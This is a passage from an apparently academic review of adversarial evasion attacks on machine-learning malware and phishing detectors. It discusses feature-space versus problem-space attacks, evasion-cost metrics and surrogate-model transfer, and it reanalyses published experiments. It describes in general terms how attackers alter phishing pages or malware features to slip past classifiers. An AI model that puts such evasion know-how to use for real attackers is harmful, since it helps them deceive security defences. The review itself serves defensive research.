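- Preserved semantics: what the altered object must still do. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the definition relies on a chosen set of tests that both versions must pass.
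- Plausibility: whether the altered object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This usually needs human judgement.
- Robustness to preprocessing: whether the changes survive automatic steps that do not involve machine learning, such as a program that deletes unused code.

A claim that an attack preserves semantics is only as strong as the tests behind it, and researchers test real objects in very different ways. Plausibility matters more for phishing than for malware because phishing victims look at the page, whereas malware victims, as Gimenez and colleagues note, never look at the bytes of the file. If an edit removes the features that make a phishing page resemble a bank's, the page may still load and be able to collect passwords, but victims will not enter them.

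These conditions explain why an attacker may miss the intended vector. Let z be the original object and T the sequence of changes made to it. The features of the altered object are then

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where δ is the intended change and η contains the side-effect features, the changes needed to keep the object working. For example, a new system call needs valid parameters and may need an extra library, and the detector may measure both. Suppose the detector flags scores of 0.5 or more and a program scores 0.70. The intended change alone would lower the score to 0.45. If the extra library raises it by 0.10, the finished program scores 0.55 and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker. They are hard to predict, since the same addition can have different side effects in different programs.

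Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results that connect the spaces. The first is that an evasive object can exist only if some change permitted by the feature-space constraints evades the detector. This result depends on the constraints allowing every feature change that a real edit can cause. An increase-only rule would forbid the inserted call C in the earlier example, because the call lowers the feature for A–B. A failed feature-space attack under that rule would therefore not show that real programs cannot evade the detector.

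The second result is a sufficient condition. A problem-space attack exists if some permitted change evades the detector and the attacker can produce every permitted change exactly in a real object. This is more than an attacker needs, since one evasive vector they can build would be enough. Most real attackers meet the first condition but not the second, so a successful feature-space attack shows only that a working attack remains possible. Pierazzi and colleagues published an extended journal version of their paper in 2025.

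In a small trial, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 11 real phishing pages that their detector had flagged, computed evasive feature vectors with full knowledge of the model, and tried to build matching pages by hand. Their best variants succeeded for six of the 11 pages, or about 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 83%. Following the inferred rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible, because the rules missed subtle dependencies between different proportions of links.

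### When no permitted change can succeed

With a precise list of permitted changes, it is sometimes possible to prove that evasion is impossible. Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if, whenever it flags a program P, it also flags every program P′ that the attacker can make from P with those changes. They prove that two properties together guarantee this:

- permitted changes never lower any feature, so φ(P) ≤ φ(P′);
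- the detector's score never falls when features rise.

If the attacker can turn P into P′, no feature of P′ is lower than in P, so the score of P′ is at least as high as that of P. If P reached the threshold, so does P′. This proof holds for changes of any number or size, unlike many guarantees from image recognition, which cover only small changes.

The guarantee depends on which changes are permitted. Gimenez and colleagues point out that some changes are much harder to make than others. Ready-made tools can add sections to a program, but removing an imported function generally requires the source code, which someone who rents malware from its developer may not have. They chose 40 features that are hard to lower without the source code, while EMBER has thousands of features. The developer has the source code and could lower some of the 40, so the guarantee would not cover an attack by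 the developer.

They also argue the converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to one that first transforms the features suitably and whose score never falls. Their proof orders programs by score, but their definition of robustness covers only the label. If the threshold is 0.5 and a permitted change lowers a score from 0.9 to 0.8, the detector still satisfies the definition although its score has fallen. The argument works if the label replaces the score, because no permitted change can turn "malicious" into "benign" in a robust detector, which makes the label a feature that attackers cannot lower. But computing that feature requires already having the robust detector, so the converse describes robust detectors without showing how to find a good one.

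*Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) argues that no method for generating evasive malware can guarantee even one successful sample for every combination of detector and malware. For example, a detector that flags everything has no evasive inputs. Such a detector would be useless, but evasion is also impossible for any malicious file that a detector flags based on features the attacker cannot change.

### Putting a price on evasion

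Most changes are possible but take effort, so researchers also try to measure that effort. Ben-Tov and colleagues list several approaches from earlier work. Some researchers count the changed features, others measure the largest single change or the overall distance between the vectors, and a few assign each change a monetary cost. Counting treats a new web address and a ten-year-old domain as equally hard to obtain. Distances have a similar problem because features use different units.

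*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, March 2026) gives each feature a value of −1 if it suggests phishing, 0 if it is neutral and +1 if it suggests a legitimate site. The attacker knows the features and roughly how hard they are to change, but not the model's parameters, training data or scores. The attacker can only increase feature values, which represents removing signs of phishing. Each change has an explicit cost, and an attack's total cost is the sum of these.

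| Feature group | −1 to 0 | −1 to +1 | 0 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, such as the page's code and address | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Semi-domain, such as the length of the domain's registration | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Infrastructure, such as domain age and traffic (base schedule) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Infrastructure (strict schedule) | 4 | Not possible | Not possible |

The two schedules differ only for infrastructure. Under the strict one, an attacker can make a suspicious infrastructure feature neutral but never fully legitimate.

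The minimal evasion cost of a detected page x, written MEC(x), is the lowest total cost of permitted moves that make the detector label it legitimate. Allagan and colleagues compute it exactly up to a budget of 18 and treat it as infinite if no evasion exists within that budget. The survival rate S(B) is the share of detected pages that an attacker with budget B cannot get past the detector:

S(B) = share of detected pages with MEC(x) > B

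Suppose a classifier detects ten pages. Eight have minimal evasion costs of 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5, and the other two cannot evade detection whatever the budget. An attacker with a budget of 2 succeeds with the six pages that cost 2 or less. The other four are still detected, so S(2) is 0.4.

| Budget B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S(B) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

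The median of the eight finite costs is 2. Excluding the two pages that cannot evade would leave this median unchanged but lower S(2) from 0.4 to 0.25. If the attacker always finds the cheapest evasion, the attack success rate is 1 − S(B), where S(B) is the survival rate. If the detector's recall was 0.90 before the attack and the pages it missed stay missed, its recall under attack at B = 2 is 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.36.

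### Results on phishing pages

Allagan and colleagues used the UCI Phishing Websites dataset, which has 11,055 sites and 30 features. They count 4,898 phishing sites, though published counts of the two classes differ. They trained four types of model on three quarters of the data: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and three ensembles of decision trees (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost, another form of boosted trees). Without an attack, all four had an AUC of at least 0.979. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen phishing site as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate one.

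The attack used a sample of 300 phishing pages that all four models had flagged. Such a sample can favour easily detected pages, but each model's median cost was the same on this sample as on the full set of pages it detected.

| Model | AUC | Median cost, 30 features | Middle half of costs, 30 features | Unable to evade, 8 features and strict costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 0% |
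| Random forest | 0.993 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 18% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.990 | 2 | 2 | 17% |
| XGBoost | 0.995 | 2 | 2 to 3 | 19% |

With all 30 features and base costs, every page could evade every model, and the median cost was 2 for each model. In the lowest-cost evasions, the three most frequently changed features accounted for 82% to 96% of all changes, depending on the model.

The last column of the table gives results for a set of eight features that emphasises infrastructure but keeps one low-cost surface feature. Accuracy without an attack was five to six percentage points lower than with all 30 features. Under base costs, the median evasion cost stayed at 2, because nearly all the lowest-cost evasions began with the surface feature. Under strict costs, between 17% and 19% of pages could no longer evade the three ensembles, because their surface feature already had its legitimate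 value and the attacker had no low-cost change to make. The median cost for pages that could still evade remained 2.

Allagan and colleagues also summarise each survival curve in a single index, the average of S(B) over budgets from 0 to 17. Every evasion costs at least 1, so S(0) is 1 and the index must be at least 1/18, or about 0.056. The four values published for a set of seven surface features are between 0.042 and 0.049, so they cannot be right. The medians, quartiles and survival rates are a safer basis for comparing the models.

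### Whether the classifier matters

Allagan and colleagues conclude from the matching medians that robustness depends on "feature economics rather than model complexity". They support this with a cost-floor proposition. Let c be the lowest cost of any single change. If a share α of the detected pages can evade detection with one change of cost c, then at least a share α have a minimal evasion cost of c or less.

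The proof uses the definition of minimal cost as the lowest cost of any evasion. Each of those pages has an evasion of cost c, so its minimal cost is at most c. These pages make up a share α of all detected pages, so if α is at least one half, the median cost is at most c.

The proposition is correct, but it does not show that the choice of classifier is irrelevant, because α depends on the classifier even when the features and costs stay the same. If a model receives all 30 features but gives no weight to the surface ones, no low-cost surface change will alter its decision, so α at a cost of 1 is zero. Such a model would probably be less accurate, but the defender might accept that. Allagan and colleagues extend the result to several classifiers by assuming that each already allows low-cost evasion for at least a share α of pages, which is most of what they conclude.

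The proposition also does not explain the median of 2. With all 30 features and base costs, Allagan and colleagues report that 31% of pages could evade at a cost of 1. The proposition then implies only that at least 31% of pages have a cost of 1, which does not determine the median. It determines the median only for the seven surface features, where the share was 62% and the median was 1. The paper also makes a stronger claim, that the median cannot exceed the lowest cost unless the defender removes every change at that cost. Its results contradict this claim, since the lowest cost was 1 and the median was 2.

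The models also differ in ways that the median does not show. The lower quartile of the costs is 1 for logistic regression and 2 for each ensemble. At least a quarter of pages could therefore evade logistic regression at a cost of 1, but fewer than a quarter could evade any given ensemble at that cost, so the reported 31% cannot hold for all four models. The difference is much larger with eight features and strict costs, where every page could evade logistic regression and nearly a fifth could not evade the ensembles. The medians are equal for these four models on one dataset, but whole-number costs of 1 or 2 are too coarse to show small differences.

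The guarantee by Gimenez and colleagues shows that full robustness would require a phishing score that never falls under the attacker's permitted moves. Those moves all make a page look more legitimate, so the detector would have to ignore every feature the attacker can change, or treat signs of legitimacy as suspicious. A useful malware detector can count suspicious components that an attacker finds hard to remove, but in this phishing model the attacker can remove the suspicious signs, so making the detector robust directly reduces its accuracy.

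### Assigned costs and missing constraints

Allagan and colleagues assigned the costs rather than measuring phishers' actual effort. A change that a phisher can make within a day costs one unit, and one that takes several weeks costs four. To justify this difference, they cite earlier findings that phishing campaigns last a median of less than 21 hours and that 95% end within 72 hours. These findings make it reasonable to rank surface changes as easier than infrastructure changes, but they do not justify adding the costs together. Four surface changes cost the same as one change to the domain's infrastructure, but a phisher might finish the surface changes in a day and wait weeks for the infrastructure change.

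The sensitivity tests vary the assigned costs. For gradient-boosted trees, doubling the cost of surface changes doubled the median evasion cost from 2 to 4, and quadrupling it gave 8. The median therefore reflects the assigned costs as much as the detector. At the quadrupled cost, moving a surface feature from −1 to 0 costs 4, as much as the same move for an infrastructure feature and more than for a semi-domain feature. The same three features still accounted for 82% of the changes, so low cost cannot be the only reason attackers choose them. The model must also rely on them heavily, which is a property of the classifier and its training.

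Allagan and colleagues describe their attacker as weaker than a real one, who could also add legitimate-looking content. Allowing such additions could only lower the minimal cost. But their attacker is stronger in that he can combine upward moves freely. The model has no relation constraints or side-effect features, so the lowest-cost evasive vector may not correspond to any real page, and a real page that evades detection could have a higher cost. The computed cost could therefore be above or below the true minimum.

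The minimal cost also assumes that the attacker can find the cheapest evasion by testing candidates against the detector. Allagan and colleagues found that, with all 30 features, base costs and a budget of 2, limiting the attacker to 50 queries raised the survival rate by at most eight percentage points. But 50 queries still provide feedback. A gray-box attacker who knows the features but never sees the detector's output has to guess which changes will work, and may use part of the budget on several that make no difference.

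## Experiments on phishing feature vectors

Apruzzese and Subrahmanian simulated an attacker who never sees the detector's output. They trained 13 kinds of classifier on each of four datasets and ran ten attacks on each of the 52 resulting detectors. Three of the attacks are fixed: one shortens the web address, one adds links to the page's code, and one does both. The other seven differ only in the share of the detector's features that the attacker knows and changes.

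Six of the 13 classifiers use decision trees: a single tree, random forest, extra trees, bagging, AdaBoost and gradient boosting. The others are logistic regression, a support vector machine, a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours (which labels a page by the most similar training pages) and two neural networks. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian tuned each classifier, trained it on 80% of a dataset and attacked it using the phishing pages in the other 20%. Without an attack, the best classifier on each dataset flagged at least 98.8% of those pages.

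### The four datasets

The table gives the sizes that Apruzzese and Subrahmanian report. They collected LNU-Phish themselves and named it after their universities, Liechtenstein and Northwestern.

| Dataset | Phishing | Legitimate | Contents | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNU-Phish (2020) | 7,861 | 15,773 | Addresses, page code, domain records, screenshots, features | 27 |
| DeltaPhish (2017) | 1,200 | 4,800 | Addresses, page code, screenshots | 27 |
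| Mendeley (2018) | 5,000 | 5,000 | Features only | 48 |
| UCI (2015) | 6,050 | 3,950 | Features only | 30 |

They built a new dataset because the existing ones have faults that make experiments hard to repeat or extend. Some list only addresses, and most phishing sites disappear soon after they go up, so nobody can measure new features on them. The Mendeley and UCI datasets contain feature vectors without the pages or addresses behind them. *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection* (Hannousse and Yahiouche, 2020) makes the same criticism of UCI's data and adds that nobody can check its quality. Every attack result on Mendeley and UCI is therefore a feature-space result, because there is no page on which to test whether a change is possible.

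LNU-Phish keeps the pages, but its collection method may have introduced a bias. The legitimate sites come from Alexa's list of the million most visited sites, and the phishing sites from two public repositories, PhishTank and OpenPhish. Hannousse and Yahiouche warn against using Alexa's list directly for detectors that measure addresses, because it gives bare domain names without the subdomains and paths that ordinary pages have. A classifier could then learn to treat short addresses as safe merely because of how the sites were collected. The LNU-Phish detectors do not seem to have relied much on address length, since shortening the address did less damage to them than to the detectors for any other dataset.

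DeltaPhish covers phishing pages that attackers hide on legitimate sites they have broken into. Such a page can inherit an old domain with a good reputation. The dataset has no reputation data, so Apruzzese and Subrahmanian computed those features themselves. Because they accessed the 2017 dataset in September 2020, the values may describe the domains as they were years after the phishing.

*PhreshPhish* (Dalton, Gowda and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing phishing datasets suffer from leakage, where information from the test data reaches the training data, and from unrealistic proportions of phishing, and that both make detectors look better than they are. UCI probably has leakage. *Explainable Machine Learning for Phishing Detection on Heterogeneous Datasets with MCP-Enabled Deployment* (2026) counts only 5,849 distinct samples in it, although the full file has 11,055 rows. If nearly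 half the rows are repeats, a random split puts exact copies of many test rows into the training set, and a classifier can score well by memorizing them. An altered row no longer matches its copy, so some of the measured drop in recall may come from losing this advantage.

### Which UCI sites are phishing

Published accounts of UCI differ on which class is larger. In Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's counts, 60.5% of the sites are phishing. Allagan and colleagues, who used the same dataset to study evasion costs, count 4,898 phishing and 6,157 legitimate sites, or 44.3% phishing.

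The dataset's official page, *Phishing Websites* (Mohammad and McCluskey, 2015), gives the total of 11,055 rows and refers readers to a separate file for the features, but it states neither the class sizes nor the meaning of the labels. The copy on OpenML, a public repository of machine-learning data, is titled *PhishingWebsites* (Mohammad, McCluskey and Thabtah) and has 4,898 rows labelled −1 and 6,157 labelled 1. *Phishing Attacks and Websites Classification Using Machine Learning and Multiple Datasets* (2021) treats −1 as phishing in both the labels and the feature values.

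The OpenML counts support that reading. One feature records whether a page disables the right mouse button, an old trick to stop visitors from inspecting it. Few pages use the trick, and only 476 of the 11,055 rows have −1 for this feature, so −1 must be the suspicious value. For the feature that describes the site's security certificate, −1 appears in 62% of the rows labelled −1 and in 8% of those labelled 1. The rows labelled −1 are therefore the phishing sites, and Allagan and colleagues report the class balance correctly.

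A subset of a dataset with 4,898 phishing rows cannot contain 6,050 of them. But if someone misread the label 1 as phishing, a subset of 10,000 rows with 6,050 "phishing" and 3,950 "legitimate" sites would be possible. The published F1 scores suggest that the counts are not just a misprint. F1 depends on the class mix, so the ratio of the classes can be calculated from F1, recall and the false-positive rate. For logistic regression on UCI, these are 0.942, 0.957 and 0.115, which imply about 0.65 legitimate sites per phishing site. The paper's counts also give 0.65, whereas the correct labels would give 1.26. However, no single ratio fits the accuracy figures in the same results, so the check is not decisive.

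The class balance alone would matter little, because recall is calculated within one class. But if the labels were reversed, the "phishing pages" in the UCI tests would be legitimate sites, and the impacts would measure how easily legitimate sites change class when altered. The UCI figures below are therefore the weakest evidence of the four, although they include the largest impacts.

### Three fixed attacks

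The attacks rely on simple guesses about what the detector examines. Phishing addresses tend to be long, so an attacker may guess that the detector measures length and shorten the address. The attacker may also guess that it examines the page's code, without knowing which properties, and add links to the attacker's own site, since ordinary pages link to their own sites. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian tested each change alone and then both together. The table gives the impact, meaning the relative drop in recall, averaged over the 13 classifiers.

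| Fixed attack | LNU-Phish | DeltaPhish | Mendeley | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter address | 0.117 | 0.751 | 0.378 | 0.628 |
| Added links | 0.244 | 0.214 | 0.303 | 0.270 |
| Both | 0.310 | 0.902 | 0.650 | 0.97 |

The combined attack removed between a third and nearly all of the detections, depending on the dataset. On UCI, nine of the 13 classifiers lost every detection, and the two changes reinforced each other. Against the random forest, the shorter address and the links had separate impacts of 0.750 and 0.112, a total of 0.862, but the combined impact was 1.000 because some pages evaded detection only after both changes.

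Shortening the address had very different effects across the datasets. The large effect on DeltaPhish is plausible, because a page hidden deep inside someone else's site often has a long path, and the detectors may have learned to rely on it. The UCI result is harder to explain, because address length alone hardly separates the classes. In the OpenML data, 83% of phishing sites and 79% of legitimate ones have the suspicious value for this feature. A classifier can still use it in combination with other features, and the attack may also have altered more than the length, since a new address changes several address features at once.

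Classifiers that perform equally well on ordinary data can react very differently to an attack. On LNU-Phish, logistic regression and the SGD model had the same recall (0.977) and the same false-positive rate (0.3%) before the attack. The combined attack had an impact of 0.015 on the first and 0.697 on the second, so their recall fell to about 0.96 and 0.30. A defender could not have predicted this difference from the ordinary test results. It is also evidence that the classifier matters as well as the features, at least for attacks that don't adapt to the model.

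### A family indexed by the share of features known

For the remaining attacks, Apruzzese and Subrahmanian write Δ for the share of the detector's features that the attacker has guessed correctly. If the detector uses 27 features and an attacker names 12, nine of them correctly, Δ is 9/27, or one third. Wrong guesses do not lower Δ, so an attacker who named 200 properties that included all 27 features would have a Δ of 1, the same as one who had read the detector's source code.

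A Δ of 30% is about eight features on LNU-Phish, nine on UCI and 14 on Mendeley. Each impact is an average over ten selections of features, a small sample given that there are 4,686,825 ways to choose nine features from 27.

| Dataset | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNU-Phish | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.157 | 0.211 | 0.255 | 0.321 | 0.356 |
| DeltaPhish | 0.030 | 0.147 | 0.238 | 0.282 | 0.363 | 0.458 | 0.421 |
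| Mendeley | 0.083 | 0.193 | 0.275 | 0.358 | 0.445 | 0.488 | 0.531 |
| UCI | 0.182 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.498 | 0.483 | 0.390 | 0.350 |

At Δ = 30%, the average detector had already lost between 16% and 43% of its detections. The average loss increases steadily with Δ on LNU-Phish and Mendeley, as Apruzzese and Subrahmanian write, but not on the other two datasets. On DeltaPhish it falls at the last step, and on UCI it peaks at Δ = 40% and then drops by almost a third.

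These averages cover 13 classifiers of very different quality, while a defender would probably run only the best one. The next table shows recall for the classifiers that Apruzzese and Subrahmanian name as best on each dataset. The recall values under attack are calculated from the published impacts.

| Dataset | Classifier | No attack | Both fixed changes | Δ = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LNU-Phish | Gradient boosting | 0.999 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
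| DeltaPhish | Gradient boosting | 0.990 | 0.00 | 0.58 |
| Mendeley | Extra trees | 0.988 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| UCI | Extra trees | 0.992 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Choosing the best classifier did not reliably protect against evasion. On the UCI dataset, the combined fixed attack completely defeated extra trees, but the classifier kept nine tenths of its recall after changing 21 of the 30 features at random.

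### Negative impacts and the decline on UCI

Some attacks made the detectors better at catching phishing. The largest improvement was for naive Bayes on UCI, where the attack's impact fell from 0.400 at a Δ of 10% to −0.735 at 70%. The classifier's recall on the phishing class was only 48.5% before the attack, so an impact of −0.735 means it rose to about 84%. On DeltaPhish, the support vector machine's recall rose from 31.9% before the attack to about 45% at a Δ of 70%.

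Apruzzese and Subrahmanian blame negative impacts on poor training, and the OpenML record supports this explanation for UCI. It lists an error rate of 7.2% for a naive Bayes classifier on the full dataset, compared with 28.5% for their own naive Bayes classifier.

Reversed labels could also have contributed. One UCI feature has the value −1 in all 4,898 phishing rows and in about three quarters of the legitimate ones. A common version of naive Bayes fits a bell curve to each feature. Because this feature never varies among the phishing sites, that version treats −1 as strong evidence of phishing and 1 as near proof that a site is legitimate. It should therefore flag almost all phishing sites and wrongly flag many legitimate ones. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian instead report low recall and a false-positive rate of 0.8%, which such a classifier would produce if the labels were reversed and legitimate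 sites counted as phishing. Random changes that turned the value from −1 to 1 would then raise recall. This is consistent with the negative impacts at high Δ, but the explanation depends on which version of naive Bayes they used.

The decline in the UCI averages is not just a result of this one classifier. Without naive Bayes, the averages are:

| Δ | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
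| All 13 classifiers | 0.182 | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.498 | 0.483 | 0.390 | 0.350 |
| Without naive Bayes | 0.164 | 0.319 | 0.447 | 0.533 | 0.542 | 0.457 | 0.440 |

The peak moves from 40% to 50%, but the average still falls, from about 0.54 at 50% to 0.44 at 70%. Eight of the 12 remaining classifiers had a lower impact at 70% than at 50%. For the random forest, it fell from 0.553 to 0.038. The decision tree's impact rose from 0.435 to 1.000, which partly offsets the decline in the average. If the decision tree is also excluded, the average falls from 0.55 to 0.39.

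On DeltaPhish, by contrast, the decline between 60% and 70% comes entirely from the support vector machine and the SGD model, which each caught only about a third of the phishing pages before any attack. The average for the other 11 classifiers rises from 0.50 to 0.53.

Chance may explain some of the irregularities. If half of all possible feature selections defeated a detector completely and the other half did nothing, the average of ten random selections would typically miss the true mean of 0.5 by about 0.16. The impact on extra trees on UCI dropped from 0.607 at 40% to 0.110 at 50%, and knowing three more features is unlikely to have made the attacker so much weaker. If Apruzzese and Subrahmanian used the same selections for all 13 classifiers, an unlucky draw would also lower the average across all of them. They do not report the spread of the ten trials, so readers cannot tell how much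 of the decline would recur if the experiment were repeated.

### Changing features is not the same as knowing them

An attacker who knows more should never do worse, because he can ignore the extra knowledge. Write K for the set of features he knows and V(K) for the highest impact he can achieve by changing only features in K. If he learns more features, so that K grows to K′, every attack that was open to him before is still open:

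if K ⊆ K′, then V(K) ≤ V(K′)

The falling averages are consistent with this, because the simulated attacker changes every feature he knows, whether or not doing so helps him. The results therefore measure the effect of changing a growing share of the features.

Reversing every feature can backfire. For example, a page might have ten yes-or-no features, six that look suspicious and four that look harmless, and a detector might flag any page with at least four suspicious features. An attacker who knows which values look suspicious needs to reverse only three of them to evade the detector. Reversing all ten makes the four harmless features suspicious, so the detector still flags the page.

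UCI resembles this example. In Mohammad and colleagues' data, 22 of the 30 features take only two values, so changing one always reverses it. For 16 of these, most phishing sites already have the value that suggests a legitimate site. A random selection of 21 features would include about 11 of the 16, and changing them would usually add suspicious signs. This may be why the impact falls at high Δ, but the explanation assumes that the experimenters attacked the real phishing sites, so it fails if the labels were reversed. If it were correct, the impact should also fall on LNU-Phish, because Apruzzese and Subrahmanian built that dataset's feature extractor on the UCI guidelines, but the averages there rose throughout.

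The fixed attacks are better evidence that the direction of the changes matters more than the number of features changed. They move a handful of features towards values that the attacker expects to look legitimate. Even if the combined attack altered six of UCI's 30 features, its Δ would be only 20%. Random changes to 20% of features had an average impact of 0.322, compared with 0.97 for the fixed attack. On DeltaPhish and Mendeley, the fixed attack also had a greater impact than random changes to 70% of the features. On LNU-Phish, however, random changes had the greater impact once they reached 60% of the features.

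Δ is therefore a poor way to rank attackers when the known features are selected at random. It does measure how much an experimenter has disturbed the input, and the results on LNU-Phish and Mendeley show that more disturbance usually means fewer detections. It would measure knowledge better if the attacker could choose which of the known features to change, but the ranking would still depend on which features those were. Allagan and colleagues found that three features account for most of the changes in the lowest-cost evasions on UCI. An attacker who knew only those three (Δ = 10%) could be more dangerous than one who knew only the other 27 (Δ = 90%).

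### Limits in both directions

The average impact of random changes understates what a skilled attacker can do with a few well-chosen ones. Allagan and colleagues computed the lowest-cost successful changes on UCI instead of drawing them at random. With a budget of 2, which allows changes to at most two features, between 72% and 78% of detected phishing sites could evade the three models for which they report this figure. By comparison, Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's random changes to 21 features had an average impact of 35%. The two attackers are not equally informed, however, because the one in Allagan and colleagues' study can test candidates against the detector until one succeeds.

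Other parts of the design overstate the attacker's abilities. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian let the attacker change reputation features, some of which most phishers cannot change. The 27 features of LNU-Phish and DeltaPhish include domain age, domain records and page rank, all of which Allagan and colleagues class as slow-changing infrastructure. A random selection of three features, roughly a Δ of 10%, has a 31% chance of including at least one of these. The chance is 67% for eight features and 98% for 19. Nearly every trial at the high end of the scale therefore let the attacker make at least one change that a phisher with a day-old site could not make.

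The random selections also ignore the dependencies between features, so some of the altered vectors may not match any possible page. Someone could check this by building matching pages for LNU-Phish and DeltaPhish, where the page code exists, but not for Mendeley or UCI. These errors skew the averages in the opposite direction from those in the previous paragraphs, and the experiments don't show which are larger, so the averages are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the success of real phishers.

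The scale leaves out an important attacker, one who starts with no knowledge of the features but may be able to learn about them by submitting pages and seeing which ones the detector blocks. Apruzzese and Subrahmanian cite earlier work that reverse-engineered the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser. The simulated attacker has a fixed Δ throughout the attack and never finds out whether a change has worked. If his Δ is zero, he changes nothing that the detector measures, so the impact is zero.

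## Experiments on malware feature vectors

In Apruzzese and Subrahmanian's phishing experiments, an attacker who knows more features also changes more of them. Most malware experiments separate knowledge of features from the number changed by giving the attacker the whole list of features and varying what else he knows, such as the learning algorithm, the training data or the way the detector encodes each feature. An attacker who never sees the detector's output has to test his changes on a surrogate model, so the main question is how many of the files that evade the surrogate also evade the target.

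### Five attackers and one Android detector

In 2017, Demontis and colleagues attacked Drebin, a detector that examines an Android app's code and its manifest, the file that lists the app's components and permissions. Each feature is 1 if the app contains a particular item, such as a permission or a network address, and 0 if it does not. The full dataset yields more than a million such items, and the experimenters kept the 10,000 that best separated the two classes. The classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM). It gives each feature x a weight w, adds up the weights of the items present, and flags the app if the total is zero or more:

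score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The five scenarios run from no knowledge to complete knowledge.

| Scenario | What the attacker knows | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero effort | Nothing | Leaves the malware as it is |
| Obfuscation | Nothing | Runs a commercial tool that disguises code |
| Mimicry | All features, plus apps of his own | Makes malware resemble benign apps |
| Limited knowledge | The same, plus the learning algorithm | Trains a surrogate and attacks that |
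| Perfect knowledge | Everything, including the weights | Attacks the detector directly |

The attacker knows none of the features in the second scenario and all of them in the third, so the study cannot show how useful a partial list would be. The obfuscation tool did little to reduce detection. Recall stayed at 90% or more at a false-positive rate of 1%, because the tool leaves the manifest and the names of system functions mostly intact.

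An attacker with perfect knowledge needed fifteen changes to cut the secure SVM's recall to 60%, compared with two for the standard SVM. The secure SVM is harder to evade because it spreads its weights more evenly. Changing K features can lower an app's score by at most the sum of the K largest absolute weights. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard SVM and 0.5 in the secure SVM, which caps every weight during training. An app with a score of 4.9 would therefore need at least two changes to evade the standard SVM and at least ten to evade the secure SVM. Demontis and colleagues describe the gain as about tenfold, although fifteen changes is 7.5 times as many as two. Without an attack, the secure SVM had slightly lower recall than the standard SVM.

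Spreading the weights across more features delays evasion but does not prevent it. After many changes, the mimicry attack produced malware vectors almost identical to those of benign apps, and no classifier can separate identical vectors. Demontis and colleagues rightly attribute this limit to the features rather than the learning algorithm.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) retested both kinds of SVM against attackers who could submit each app up to twenty times. With random additions, 74.2% of the malware evaded the standard SVM and 54.3% evaded the evenly weighted one, but with the strongest attack, more than 98% evaded each. The 2017 finding therefore holds for weak attackers and for those who can make only a few changes.

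### Knowing the calls but not the encoding

In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense*, Huang, Verma and colleagues (2019) varied how well the attacker knew the detector's features. The detector was a neural network belonging to the security company McAfee. Each of its 491 features was based on how often a program made a certain API call, a request to the operating system. The detector transformed the raw counts and scaled them to between 0 and 1. The simulated attacker could add calls but not remove them.

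The strength of the attack depends on θ, the amount added to each changed feature, and γ, the largest share of the features that the attacker may change. With 491 features, a γ of 0.005 allows two changes and 0.025 allows twelve. An attack with θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 raises two features by a tenth of their range. Huang and colleagues plotted recall against each parameter while holding the other fixed.

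| Attacker | Surrogate | Strength | Target's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the whole system | None | 12 features, θ = 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Knows the exact features | Neural network with the same features | 2 features, θ = 0.1 | 0.147 |
| Knows only that the detector uses API calls | Neural network with yes-or-no features | Not stated | 0.695 |

The attacker in the last row guessed that each feature records only whether a call occurs. His additions sharply reduced the surrogate's recall but had much less effect on the target. Suppose the target's feature for some call reaches 1 when a program makes that call a hundred times. Adding the call once to a program that never made it moves the surrogate's feature from 0 to 1, but the target's only from 0 to 0.01. Adding it another 99 times would raise the target's feature to 1 but leave the surrogate's unchanged, so although the attacker has the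 right list of calls, he cannot use his surrogate to work out how many to add.

Even so, the attack did some damage with the wrong encoding. Huang and colleagues report a "transfer rate" of 0.305 for this case. This is one minus the recall, so it includes any malware that the target already missed. Elsewhere in the paper, the undefended target has a recall of 0.883 on unaltered malware, possibly from a different test set. If that figure applies here, the impact was about 0.21 with the guessed encoding, meaning that the detector lost about a fifth of its detections, compared with 0.83 with the exact features.

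The drop in the attack's success from complete knowledge to exact features is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's having less knowledge, but the attacker changed twelve features in one case and two in the other. The surrogate also seems to have had better data than the threat model allows. The attacker supposedly knows nothing about the training data, yet the surrogate's 57,170 training files appear to be a subset of the target's own, which McAfee supplied. In a later test of defences, the undefended target caught 30.4% of altered files with about nine changed features, about twice its recall of 0.147 with two. That test used a smaller set with fewer duplicates, so the 0.147 may depend heavily on which files the experimenters counted.

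### Why success on a surrogate can mislead

An attack can work on one model and fail on another. For example, suppose a malicious app scores 1.5 on both the surrogate and the target, and each model flags any app that scores zero or more. The attacker can add item A or item B.

| | Effect of adding A | Effect of adding B | Score after adding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 (evades) |
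| Target | −0.4 | −2.0 | 1.1 (flagged) |

The attacker picks A because it evades the surrogate. He has no reason to pick B, which would have evaded the target but not the surrogate. Both models may be equally accurate on ordinary apps even if they rely on different features.

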